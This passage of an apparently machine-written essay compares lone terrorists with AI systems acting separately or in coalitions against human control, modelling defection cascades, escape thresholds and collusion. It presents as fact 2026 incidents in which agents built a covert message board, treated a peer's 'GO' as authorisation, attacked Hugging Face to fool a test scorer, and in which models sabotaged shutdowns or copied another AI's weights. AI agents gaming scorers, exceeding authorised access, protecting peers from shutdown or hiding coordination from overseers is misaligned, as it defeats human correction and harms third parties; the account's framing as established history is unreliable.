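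Leakage looks more useful in hindsight than it would have been at the time. Investigators who already know who the attacker was can search for every remark he made, while many people who make similar remarks never attack anyone. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* (Amman, Kupper and Meloy, 2026) found that the man who carried out the deadliest antisemitic attack in US history had shown 72% of the warning signs on a standard checklist, yet nobody stopped him.

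Even when the authorities see a warning, they may misjudge it. Officials knew about emails between Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, and a radical cleric, but saw no threat in them. Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. In Britain, the teenager who killed three girls at a dance class in Southport had been referred three times to government prevention programmes, according to *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs*.

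How plots come to light also varies. In the RUSI-led data, intelligence work uncovered 88% of the religiously motivated attackers who were caught, while 40% of the right-wing ones were found partly by chance, according to Professional Security's *Lone actor terror study*.

### Did it achieve anything?

Garfinkel compared two movements that claimed to have no leaders. The Earth Liberation Front (ELF), a radical environmental movement, came close to Beam's model. Anyone who followed its published guidelines could damage property in its name, and a press office publicised the results. The FBI estimated that ELF and the related Animal Liberation Front committed about 600 crimes in the United States between 1996 and the early 2000s, causing over $42 million in damage. A 1998 fire at the Vail ski resort in Colorado accounted for $12 million of that.

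Garfinkel could not tell whether ELF's supporters had set the Vail fire, because anyone could claim a crime on the movement's behalf. In 2006, US prosecutors charged members of an organised group with setting it, after a former member had secretly recorded his associates for the FBI. So people who knew each other carried out the most costly of the ELF attacks that Garfinkel lists, and an informer exposed them, as Beam would have predicted.

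Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) wanted to close the animal-testing company Huntingdon Life Sciences. Between 2000 and 2002, its campaign of protest and harassment drove away the company's banks and insurer, the dealers in its shares and many of its shareholders. The British government had to provide the company with a bank account and agree to arrange its insurance. Garfinkel thinks SHAC only looked leaderless, because somebody had to obtain confidential documents, run the websites and tell supporters when to protest.

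Garfinkel concludes that movements without structure cannot achieve political change, because politics requires people to organise and make decisions. The two movements he studied are not enough to establish this, and Spaaij's case studies include a possible exception. Yigal Amir, who opposed giving up land in the West Bank, assassinated the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995. The peace process later stalled, though historians disagree about how much the murder contributed. If it did contribute, it was because one man killed a leader who was very hard to replace, not because the acts of many attackers added up.

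Kaczynski's failure is more typical. He killed three people and injured 23 in an attempt to slow technological progress, but it continued. Attacks may even strengthen the governments they are meant to weaken. Spaaij notes that fear of lone attackers led the United States to add a "lone wolf provision" to its foreign intelligence surveillance law.

### Are AIs likely to be as few and as weak?

Spaaij's 88 attackers amount to about two a year among hundreds of millions of people. If AIs defected that rarely, 100,000 deployments would probably not produce a single serious case. But in AISI's cyber exercise, agents overstepped the limits in 10 of 122 runs. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since killing people is far worse than most of what the agents did and the institute had switched off some safeguards. Still, the difference is so large that the rarity of lone attackers gives little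 reassurance about AIs.

A person who attacks alone risks death or a long prison sentence for a cause that the attack will hardly advance, which is an extreme form of the free-rider problem in revolts. Those who attack anyway often have private motives too. Spaaij found that lone attackers tend to mix personal frustrations with political aims, and Europol describes online networks that promote violence whose members mostly want status. An AI may need much less motive, because breaking a rule can be the quickest way to finish its task.

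AIs would also lose less skill by acting alone. A terrorist organisation is useful partly because its members know different things, while every copy of a capable model has the same broad knowledge. Gill, Horgan and Deckert found no uniform profile among lone attackers, according to Radicalisation Research's *Bombing Alone*. But if one copy of a model can break into a system, thousands of others probably can too, and each may be able to try within minutes.

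Equal skill has a drawback for the AIs, because if one copy can't get past a filter, the others may also fail, whereas ten people would bring different ideas. AIs acting alone would still lack supplies and could attack only what they can reach with the access and computing power they have, so Becker's phrase "weak opportunists" may describe them quite well. For the same reason, limiting what AIs can reach may work better than guessing which of them will defect, just as Palombi and Gomis preferred controls on weapons to new powers for the security services.

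Breivik caused 39% of the European deaths in one of 98 plots. If harm from AI defections were as uneven, the total would depend mainly on whether an exceptional case occurred. A tenfold increase in defections would then be dangerous mostly because it created ten times as many chances for such a case, and the resulting disaster would look more like the work of a single rogue AI than the sum of many small acts.

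### Logs and an off switch

AIs may be easier to catch than people, because a developer's logs don't depend on what an AI chooses to reveal, whereas lone attackers leak by choosing to talk. But a friend who hears about a planned attack understands at once that it is serious, while a log may go unread. Logs can also be misread, as happened with Hasan's emails, which officials had but misinterpreted.

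Garfinkel points out that an ideology has no "off" switch. A movement could have no members for years, until somebody found its writings and acted on them. Developers can at least recall a model. Garfinkel also feared that harsh sentences would attract recruits by making the cause look just. A recall seems less likely to do that.

Training text may be the closest thing AIs have to such writings. Anthropic's researchers think some of their models misbehaved partly because they were trained on stories about hostile AIs. Withdrawing a model does not remove those stories, or news reports of what the model did, from the text developers use to train its successors. But developers can filter that text, whereas governments cannot filter what every potential attacker reads.

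### A shared cause is weak coordination

Beam thought his strategy could work because people with the same philosophy "generally react to given situations in similar ways", and so would not act at random without a commander. This is close to the idea of correlated misalignment, with a shared ideology in place of shared training.

People who share a cause also know that others are fighting for it, and they learn from them. Garfinkel argues that news coverage works as feedback, since people copy the attacks that get attention and forget the rest. Amir is said to have decided to act at the funeral of Baruch Goldstein, who had killed 29 Muslims in Hebron. Amman and colleagues found that the Tree of Life attack influenced the writings of later lone attackers.

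Under Carlsmith's definition, cells coordinate if they attack because they expect others to join in, but someone who copies an earlier attack without expecting help does not. Leaderless resistance as Beam imagined it is therefore closer to a coalition than to uncoordinated resistance, while Kaczynski, who put together his own ideology, is closer to the uncoordinated case.

Beam's followers and ELF had a common cause, publicity and a strategy written for them, but they still didn't defeat their opponents. AIs with nothing in common but a flaw in their training would have none of these advantages, so their chances of succeeding separately look even worse than the historical record suggests.

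However, these movements failed to reach very ambitious goals. Beam's followers wanted to replace a government, and ELF wanted to end the exploitation of nature, which would take far more than arson. Separate AIs could cause people to lose control without achieving any common aim, and they could do damage from a better position. Nearly all the lone attackers were outside the institutions they opposed, and they mostly attacked civilians, so the police and the courts could still respond. An AI that monitors other AIs is already part of the system meant to stop misaligned ones.

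## Whether separate acts must coincide in time

Lone attackers strike months or years apart, which gives the police time to deal with one before the next appears. Carlsmith raises the same difficulty for uncoordinated resistance. If people lose control only when several AIs have gone rogue, anyone who fears this outcome has to explain why the AIs would all do so around the same time. The further apart they act, the more time people have to catch and correct one before another starts. He thinks the timing needs explaining even if each AI could go rogue easily. That ease gives an AI a reason to act, but it doesn't explain why the AI would act in the same month as the others.

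The objection applies only to harms that need several defections in progress at once. Unrepaired damage accumulates even when the acts that cause it happen at different times. If AIs disable 50 safeguards a year and nobody repairs them, five will be gone after about five weeks on average.

### Fifty defections a year

Suppose AIs commit 50 serious defections a year, independently and at random times, and that people are in danger whenever five or more are in progress. The average number in progress, *a*, is the yearly number multiplied by the correction time in years. For a correction time of one week, *a* is 50 × 7/365, or about 0.96. The chance that at least five are in progress at a given moment is then

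$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{4}\frac{e^{-a}a^k}{k!}$$

which is about 0.3%. If correction takes a month, it is about 40%.

| Correction time | Average number in progress | Chance of five or more | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.14 | 1 in 2.8 million | negligible |
| 1 week | 0.96 | 0.3% | negligible |
| 2 weeks | 1.9 | 5% | 0.003% |
| 1 month | 4.2 | 40% | 1% |
| 3 months | 12.5 | 99.5% | 80% |

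Carlsmith's objection is therefore very strong when people correct defections within days and has almost no force when they take three months, even though the AIs behave the same way in every row.

The 0.3% is less reassuring than it looks, because it applies only to a single moment. The number of acts in progress would still reach five about twice every three years and stay there for a day or two each time. That may not matter if people would lose control only after being outnumbered for weeks, but it matters a great deal if a single day is enough.

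The calculation depends only on the average correction time, so a few slow corrections can offset many quick ones. If people correct 45 of the 50 defections in a day and the other five take 61 days each, the average is still one week. Correction time includes the time before anyone notices, which was about three months in the New South Wales bushfire case. However, most of the incidents of 2026 were far too minor to count among the 50.

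The example assumes that responders always have time for the next case. If they don't, correction takes longer as cases accumulate, and the true chances are higher than those in the table. The example also assumes that the defections are independent, which is the assumption most likely to be wrong.

### What could bring defections together

A shared flaw explains why many AIs might be willing to defect, but something else has to explain why they would do so at around the same time. Carlsmith suggests a war, a natural disaster or some other breakdown in the social order. Any of these could make a grab for power more likely to succeed, and so change the incentives of many AIs at once. Christiano gives the example of a hot war, which would make it harder for people to notice strange behaviour and to intervene.

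In the example, a war would therefore make defections more frequent and slower to correct. If it triples the rate from 50 to 150 a year and people still correct each defection in a week, the chance that five or more are in progress at once rises from 0.3% to about 16%. If the rate stays at 50 but correction takes a month, the chance is 40%. If both change, it is 99.5% once the war has lasted more than a month.

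AIs could also act at the same time because they reach the same level of capability at the same time. If several developers train similar models at similar times, all of those models may become able to resist within a few months of each other. Suppose ten models each defect once, at a random time after they become capable of it, and each defection takes a month to correct. If the ten defections are spread over a year, the chance that at least five are in progress at a given moment is about 0.07%. If they are spread over two months, the chance is 62% in the middle of that period. Competition between developers keeps their models close in ability, so it would make defections more likely to overlap.

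One visible defection could prompt others. Carlsmith gives several reasons why an AI might follow a first mover. The first mover might cause disorder that makes resistance easier, or the others might want a share of what it gains if it succeeds. They might also fear that people will respond to its capture in ways that leave every other AI worse off, such as imposing stricter controls or recalling the whole model family.

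However, a visible first mover also alerts people. If they then cut the correction time from two weeks to one, the chance of five defections being in progress at once falls from 5% to 0.3%, and returning it to 5% would take about twice as many defections a year. Whether the first defection helps or harms the others depends largely on whether the other AIs react faster than people do.

The threat of replacement gives an AI a deadline, and AIs with the same deadline may act at the same time. In the earlier escape example, an AI that considers deletion as bad as a failed escape would try to escape if its chance of success were above about 3.3%, compared with 22% for an AI that expects to stay in service. A developer that announced the retirement of several such models on one date could therefore provoke several escape attempts just before that date. There is little evidence that current models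 reason this way, and the threat of replacement did not make Gemini 2.5 Pro resist shutdown in Google DeepMind's test.

### Rivals that can't wait

An AI that expects powerful rivals also has a reason to act early. If it waits, it may gain skill and resources, but more AIs with different aims will appear, and any of them might defeat it.

Suppose an AI's chance of overcoming human control is 1% now and doubles every year, and that if humans lose, every AI then in existence is equally likely to end up in control. If there is one AI now and the number grows by half each year, its best choice is to wait about six and a half years, when it is certain to beat humans and has about a 7% chance of ending up in control. If the number of AIs instead triples each year, its chance of ending up in control falls over time, so its best choice is to strike immediately, with a 1% chance.

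The AIs with the worst prospects are then the most likely to attack early. If most AIs were in this position, people would see a long series of weak attempts, starting soon after the first such AIs appeared. Those attempts would be much easier to handle than a few strong, simultaneous ones, and each would give people reason to expect more. Rival AIs would also have a reason to report one another, since doing so would remove a competitor and earn human trust.

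This argument assumes that each AI wants the whole future for itself and gets nothing if a rival wins. AIs that could agree to divide the gains would have less reason to hurry. The argument also leaves out any aversion to failure and any inhibition. In the escape example, an attempt with a 1% chance of success is worth −114 and deletion is worth −100, so even an AI facing deletion wouldn't make the attempt. Early, hopeless attacks would come only from AIs with fewer scruples or less fear of failure than the AI in this example.

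Rivalry might even cause separate attempts to coincide. If a developer released a model clearly stronger than all the others, every older AI with ambitions of its own would learn at about the same time that its chances of success were about to get worse.

### Christiano's two equilibria

In his 2023 talk, Christiano explained how misaligned AIs might all behave well for a long time and then all behave badly. As long as takeover is impossible, every model would lose by attempting it, because people or other AIs would undo whatever it did. Once AIs could take over by acting jointly, an attempt makes sense for one AI only if the others will try too.

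This produces two stable situations, or equilibria. In one, people are basically in control, and each AI leaves things as they are because the others would crush it if it rebelled. In the other, people have no control, and no AI is deterred from rebelling because each knows the rest will rebel too. Christiano compares this to a human revolt or coup.

The escape example shows how the same AIs could end up in either situation. Each AI does better by resisting if its chance of success is above 22%. Suppose the chance of success equals the share of AIs that resist. If every AI expects fewer than 22% of them to resist, none will, and if every AI expects more than 22% to resist, all will. The AIs have the same aims in both cases, and their behaviour confirms their expectations.

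Christiano also thought that the good equilibrium becomes less stable as AIs become more powerful, because fewer of them need to defect before the rest can tell which side is likely to win. If they were strong enough that the chance of success was twice the share of AIs resisting, the tipping point in the example would fall from 22% to 11%.

The world could move from one equilibrium to the other through what he called a cascading loss of control. A few systems decide that takeover would probably succeed and start doing strange things. This makes a human loss of control more plausible, so more systems conclude that control is breaking down. Each then tries to seize its own small part of the world, such as the process that determines its reward. AIs might also tell one another that it is time to act, but the cascade can happen without this.

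How much warning people get depends on what the AIs want. Christiano thought that an AI that would love to control its own computer for even thirty seconds would cause small, local failures, which could be a great source of evidence. He worried about how developers would respond. If they simply train AIs not to repeat each failure, the AIs may learn to behave well, or they may learn that bad behaviour works only when it is too big for people to correct. He did not know which they would learn.

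Small, early defections are scattered in time, and people can correct them. If training removes these but leaves the AIs willing to defect when defection would work, the remaining defections will tend to happen at the same favourable moment. The number of incidents would fall whether the developer had solved the problem or only postponed it, so the developer couldn't tell which from the count.

Christiano presented this as speculative and put its likelihood in the tens of percent. He also expected clear experimental evidence to appear in advance if the problem was real.

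### Granovetter's hundred rioters

Christiano's account treats AIs as having the same tipping point. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) showed how much differences between individuals can matter. He defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. For someone deciding whether to join a riot, the threshold is the point where the benefits begin to outweigh the drawbacks. The drawbacks shrink as the riot grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter.

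He imagined 100 people in a square, each with a different threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0, who will riot alone, breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the instigator breaks a window and nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The two crowds are almost identical, but Granovetter pointed out that newspapers would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

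In general, if *r(t)* is the share of people rioting at time *t* and *F(x)* is the share with a threshold of *x* or less, then

$$r(t+1) = F[r(t)]$$

The riot stops growing when the share of people rioting no longer changes from one step to the next, that is, when *F(r)* = *r*. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the thresholds are closely bunched, few people are willing to start, and the riot never exceeds about six people. Once the standard deviation passes about 12.2, the final number jumps to nearly 100. He found no obvious sociological explanation for the jump, which comes only from how the individual decisions combine.

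Chance also affects the size of a riot. If crowds of 100 gather at random from a city whose population has the thresholds in the first example, about half will produce no rioters or just one. Someone who watched a few crowds disperse could easily conclude that the city was safe, even though the next crowd might produce a large riot.

A quiet period is therefore weak evidence that AIs are safe. If AIs have thresholds, the absence of a cascade may only mean that the right instigator has not yet appeared. Equally, a mass defection wouldn't prove that most AIs had been strongly opposed to human control, since many might have had high thresholds.

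Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, note that Granovetter's paper included no empirical test. They also question his assumption that people act exactly when they reach their threshold. In their simulations, people occasionally acted too early or too late, with an average error rate of about 3%. In groups of 100 with the bell-curve thresholds at the critical spread, only a quarter of cascades reached nearly everyone when people made no errors, but all of them did within about 25 rounds when errors were included. With errors, cascades in groups of 1,000 took about ten rounds, while groups of ten remained very unpredictable.

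Premature action can fill a gap that would otherwise stop a cascade. Macy and Evtushenko call this spontaneous instigation, and it has more chances to occur in larger groups. This is worrying for AI because deployed AIs are numerous and behave somewhat randomly. If 10,000 copies of a model each had a one in 1,000 chance of acting too soon, about ten would do so. However, these results, like Granovetter's, come from a model of hypothetical people.

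Neither model includes anyone who removes rioters. Suppose the 100 individuals are AIs that each defect a day after seeing enough others defecting, and people permanently correct each AI seven days after it defects. The cascade grows by one AI a day until the eighth joins. By then people have corrected the first, so only seven are active, and the ninth, which needs to see eight, never joins. If the AIs respond within an hour instead, all 100 join in just over four days, before people have corrected even the first. Correction time therefore matters in a cascade too, relative to how quickly the AIs react to one another.

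The closest real example is an agent that kept attacking Hugging Face because its peers did. But those agents were exchanging messages, so the case doesn't show that AIs would follow one another without communicating.

### Why revolutions surprise people

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) uses the fact that nobody can see a threshold to explain why the French Revolution of 1789, the Russian Revolution of February 1917 and the Iranian Revolution of 1978–79 surprised almost everyone, including people with everything to lose. A CIA study in September 1977 found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, sixteen months before he went into exile. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Lenin told an audience in Switzerland early in 1917 that older men like him would not live to see Russia's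 great explosion.

Kuran argues that people who dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak, which he calls preference falsification. In his model, as in Tullock's account of revolution, people choose sides for private reasons. They consider the rewards and punishments for taking a public position and the discomfort of professing something they don't believe. As the opposition appears to grow, supporting it becomes more rewarding, and more people do so openly. A minor event that makes the opposition look slightly larger can therefore bring down a government that seemed secure.

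A revolution looks inevitable afterwards, because people reveal the grievances they had been hiding and historians can easily use them to explain it. The same would probably happen after a cascade among AIs. People would look back at the tens of thousands of incidents in 2026 and see obvious warnings, but the incidents would look the same today even if no cascade were coming.

Kuran's model includes the discomfort of pretending, unlike Tullock's, in which people join as soon as they benefit from joining. Kuran thinks this discomfort explains why some of the Shah's supporters held out at great risk even after he had fallen. A cascade stops when it reaches enough participants who sincerely prefer the existing order. AIs that obey only because it is convenient would therefore switch sides, while AIs with strong inhibitions against betraying people would resist the pressure for longer. Kuran's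 model also gives some people more weight than others, so a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a remote peasant. By analogy, the sincerity of the AIs that run monitoring and security should matter most.

There are good reasons to think that people would be less surprised by AIs than the Shah was by his subjects. Developers can put a model in a simulation where resistance seems likely to succeed and see what it does, but a king can't test his subjects this way. The method fails if the model recognises the simulation, as GPT-6 Astra often did in tests for the UK's AI Security Institute. Kuran's theory also assumes that people have a settled private preference to hide. A current model may have no settled view of human control, in which case its behaviour in a crisis would be unpredictable even though it wasn't hiding a preference.

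### Does joining a revolt count as acting alone?

Carlsmith notes that AIs that had not coordinated beforehand can start to do so once one of them visibly rebels. Others might join in the hope of being part of a winning coalition and sharing the spoils. He thinks this blurs the line between coordinated and uncoordinated takeovers, though it resembles the uncoordinated kind because the AIs need not have communicated in advance.

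An AI that joins an attack already under way may still count as acting alone, depending on why it joins. Suppose an attack has disabled the monitors at a data centre, and an AI there takes the opportunity to copy itself elsewhere. It benefits from the attack, but it would do the same if a storm had cut the power to the monitors, so its action is still uncoordinated. If the AI copies itself because it expects the attacker to keep responders busy until it has finished, it is counting on help, and so it is coordinating.

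One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the AI would still act if it knew that all the other defectors were about to stop. Someone who loots a shop because the police have already fled would go ahead, while someone who joins a crowd for protection would go home. Most of Granovetter's rioters join for protection, and the AIs in Christiano's bad equilibrium are in the same position, because rebelling makes sense for them only if the others rebel too.

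Much of what could make AIs defect at the same time therefore also makes their defections less separate. A war or a shared deadline can align the timing of AIs that take no account of one another, so these are the clearest ways for uncoordinated acts to coincide. A cascade may begin that way, with a few AIs each reacting to a crisis, and become a coalition by anticipation as later AIs start to rely on the others.

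## When separate resistance becomes joint action

AIs can start to rely on one another without a war or a visible revolt. An AI might notice what others are doing, copy it, use something they left behind, exchange messages with them, divide up work and eventually make agreements. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI went through all these steps in under five days, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face during that time.

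An AI that copies another's trick is still acting alone, because it doesn't need the other to do anything more. The same is true of an AI that reuses an abandoned account, as agents did in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise. An AI stops acting alone when it leaves a note in the hope of an answer, or skips a task because it expects another AI to do it.

### From a note to a message board

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an AI must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them and meant each to work alone. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later studied the agents' messages and written reasoning at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*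 (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of one internal research model. The rest were probably all copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

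One agent, which called itself PHASEONE10841, noticed traces of other agents in a shared software system. Late on 8 July, after concluding that its task was impossible, it left a short request for help there. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

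These channels often began by accident. OpenAI found that they usually started when an agent left itself a note as a memory aid, and other agents found it and realised they could reply. The company thinks this behaviour grew out of training agents to work in teams.

On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the shared system while fixing a security problem, which erased the agents' messages on an earlier board. It restarted its tests the next day, and new agents were communicating again within about 20 hours. PHASEONE10841 set up its own board without knowing that others had set up a smaller one five hours earlier.

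### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents were more interested in how the test's scorer worked than in stealing the test's answers. Theft had at first seemed to be their aim, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they had read the paper describing the test and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the specified flaw. They hoped that Hugging Face held information that would help them fool the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check which flaw they had used, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

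The researchers had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help their peers. Many had several motives, and the researchers had no time to check the classifications carefully.

The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but rarely about deceiving people. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents worked together against limits that people had set, but there is no sign that they planned to end human control. From outside, they looked like a single attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before OpenAI identified its agents, attributed the attack to "an autonomous AI agent system".

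### Dividing the work

About ten hours after the board began, another agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 arrived with a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 gave it a file of notes, and the newcomer then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the newcomer. Agents also adopted rules for asking others to wait and for vetoing plans.

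The rules worked unevenly. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Some agents overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to pause. On 13 July, after one agent impersonated another by mistake, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them.

Agents also took instructions from each other too readily. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system because its task did not cover doing so. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined the attack, though a few agents refused on ethical grounds.

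Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, although Olson's theory suggests the agents should have left the burdensome work to others. In one of the few explicit trades, two agents each agreed to guard a file for the other. Most agents shared their discoveries freely, and some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing.

Many agents had little to lose. Those that had seen a flag too early believed the scorer would fail them anyway, and recruiters looked for agents whose budgets had nearly run out. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational". In a hypothetical case, an agent with a 5% chance of passing could run an experiment that would destroy that chance but raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. A selfish agent would refuse, but one that cares about each peer's success 2% as much as its own would accept,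 because it values the others' gain at 0.06 (300 × 0.01 × 0.02) and its own loss at 0.05.

However, the agent that first proposed one such experiment prepared to run it, then cancelled minutes before submitting its answer because it judged the risk to its own task too high.

### Nearly identical agents with compatible aims

The case is good evidence that copies of one model cooperate readily when they have similar tasks and can contact each other. It is much weaker evidence that AIs from different developers would cooperate. GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined in, but OpenAI had built them too. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents. These reports suggest that the behavior is not unique to OpenAI's models, but they don't show that models from rival companies would work together.

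The agents also had little to fight over. A general way to fool the scorer would have helped all of them, and one agent's success took nothing from another's. AIs that each wanted control of the future would have to divide it, and nothing in July tested whether AIs could do that. When the agents competed over shared files and machines, they argued and got in each other's way.

The 1,200 agents were probably only a few per cent of those OpenAI launched, and most of the others may never have found the board. OpenAI had also left out many of the safeguards it uses with customers. In later tests of how readily its models attacked computer systems during ExploitGym, OpenAI's usual instructions and software cut the rate of attacks by more than a hundredfold in some cases.

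The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the roughly 1,300 transcripts, since most were extremely long. It often adopted the agents' point of view, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code under a misleading description. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the model was lying but could not rule it out. They suspect that its summaries made the agents look better coordinated than they were.

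### Cooperation without messages

More capable AIs might not need a message board to coordinate. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an online essay about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), criticises the idea that people could stay safe by setting misaligned AIs against each other.

The essay starts from the claim that for any situation and goal there is a best action, which better reasoners are more likely to find. Very capable AIs should therefore come to reason alike, and each could predict the others by examining its own thinking. An AI that decided to cover for the others and share the gains could infer that they had decided the same. One that planned to cheat could infer that they planned to cheat too, which would leave it worse off. The deal would exclude people because they and the AIs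 cannot predict each other well enough. The essay compares the AIs to two criminals who know each other so well that they give the police the same alibi without rehearsing it.

AIs that can predict each other's choices may still have no reason to trust each other. Suppose each of two AIs can either cover for the other or report it to people. If both cover, each gets 10, and if both report, each gets 2. If only one reports, it gets 12 and the other gets −100. Each AI does better by reporting, whatever the other does. Two AIs that reason this way will both report, and each will correctly predict that the other will, so thinking alike does not help them cooperate.

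The essay's argument needs each AI to treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose, which is a disputed view in decision theory. If *q* is the chance that the two choose alike, covering then looks better when

$$10q-100(1-q) > 2q+12(1-q)$$

or when *q* is above about 93%. If betrayal cost the victim only 10, the threshold would fall to 73%. Raising the reward for a lone informer from 12 to 30, with betrayal still costing 100, moves the threshold only from 93% to 94%. So in this example, what an AI stands to lose if another reports it matters more than what it could earn by reporting.

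The author replies that a way of reasoning that leaves every AI worse off is a bad one, so capable AIs would abandon it. But an AI that abandoned it alone would get −100, so the AIs would have to change together, which is the coordination problem they started with.

Another, simpler argument doesn't depend on the AIs reasoning identically. Powerful groups that hate each other still exploit weaker ones, because they negotiate with each other faster and more often than with their victims. In one example, a tribe tries to play two colonial powers against each other. The powers meet far more often than either meets the tribe, so each learns of the scheme and can outbid the tribe's offer. AIs could have a similar advantage over people, particularly if they could hide messages in ordinary text or check each other's code.

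One commenter objected that colonial powers mostly fought each other, while tribes chose sides with very different results. The commenter also expected partly aligned AIs to form a coalition around humanity, which misaligned AIs would have to oppose. The author admitted not addressing the best version of the optimistic argument, but asked how often colonised peoples had ended up better off. This seems a fair reply on the history, since rivalry between empires rarely saved the people they fought over. The point about partly aligned AIs is harder to answer, and depends on whether developers can build AIs that sincerely side with people.

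Another commenter doubted that AIs would get the chance to bargain, because much software handles one request and keeps no memory of it, with no information about who sent it or whether anyone is watching. The July attack partly supports this objection, since OpenAI found that agents using very large amounts of reasoning were mainly responsible. But it also shows how such limits can fail, because the message board kept the agents' notes after they stopped running.

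The agents benefited from thinking alike. They immediately understood messages that seemed too terse to make sense on their own, and two of them independently invented personal mailboxes five hours apart. But they still sent about 3,800 messages to coordinate their work, and they overwrote each other's files. Copies of one model that could predict each other perfectly would have needed far fewer messages. Silent cooperation of the kind in the essay therefore looks well beyond these models, though the essay is about much more capable ones.

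### Models that protect other models

One AI can also help another without any agreement between them. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), by Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and others, tested this by giving models from several developers tasks that would lead to another AI's shutdown, after telling them about their past dealings with it. Some models protected the other AI without being asked, by introducing errors into their work, disabling the shutdown or copying its weights elsewhere. They did this more often for an AI that had cooperated with them, but sometimes also for one that had not.

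The researchers designed these situations to see whether models would protect each other, so the results don't show how often models do this in ordinary work. The protected AI had not asked for help and may never have known it was being helped, so there was no alliance. But the resistance was no longer strictly uncoordinated, because one AI was helping another.

The help may also depend on which model needs it. In the transcript-labelling experiment, Claude models were far more likely than other developers' models to protect another Claude model's refusals.

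Silence may be more common than active protection. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that considered alerting people to what the others were doing. They found between three and six, and none of them alerted anyone. Some thought it was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. Their silence helped the attackers but did not require loyalty.

### A phase or an end state?

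Among similar AIs that share a system, uncoordinated resistance probably doesn't last long, because one attempt to communicate can end it. If each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving a note that others can find and use, there is an 86% chance that at least one will. With 200 agents, the chance is 2%. The July agents moved past this phase in less than a day, and after 13 July another group found the old board and adopted its system of signed messages.

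The uncoordinated phase could last much longer among AIs that cannot find each other, such as copies of one model that each hide failed checks in a separate office. AIs with conflicting aims might also not cooperate, or might cooperate briefly and then come into conflict over the gains. Developers can also make cooperation less likely by isolating agents and limiting how long they run. OpenAI is training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, including those from other agents.

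Similar AIs are the most likely both to be misaligned at the same time and to join forces. Resistance is therefore most likely to stay uncoordinated when similar AIs work in isolation from each other, or when dissimilar AIs share a flaw but have different goals.

Even a short period of uncoordinated resistance could matter, because AIs acting separately can disable monitors and corrupt records before any of them have made contact. An alliance formed afterwards would face weaker oversight without having had to plan the damage.

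## How dangerous it is compared with a coalition

A coalition of AIs would probably be harder to defeat than the same AIs acting separately, but it is harder to form. The comparison should include a third scenario, a single dominant AI, because measures that prevent one AI from taking over can make both coalitions and uncoordinated resistance more likely.

### What each scenario needs

An AI could take over alone only with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world completely. The table combines Carlsmith's conditions for each scenario with the requirement that separate acts add up.

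| | Single dominant AI | Coalition | Uncoordinated resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AIs | One | Enough to win together | More than people and loyal AIs can contain |
| Strength of each AI | Able to overpower everyone else, including other AIs | Can be modest if there are many allies | Can be modest, but each must evade correction for a while |
| Agreement | None | The AIs must be able to coordinate, willing to share the gains, and prefer that deal to one with humans | None |
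| Timing | The AI picks its moment | The allies pick a moment together | Enough defections must fall within the correction time, unless their damage lasts |
| Combined effect | Not an issue | Allies must not betray each other | Separate acts must not cancel out |

A coalition needs its members to agree, which is hard to achieve. Carlsmith asks why a large group of people doesn't get together and steal everything a man called Bob owns. Ethics and the law are part of the answer, but the thieves would also have to organise, each would get only a small share, and they would have no particular reason to choose Bob.

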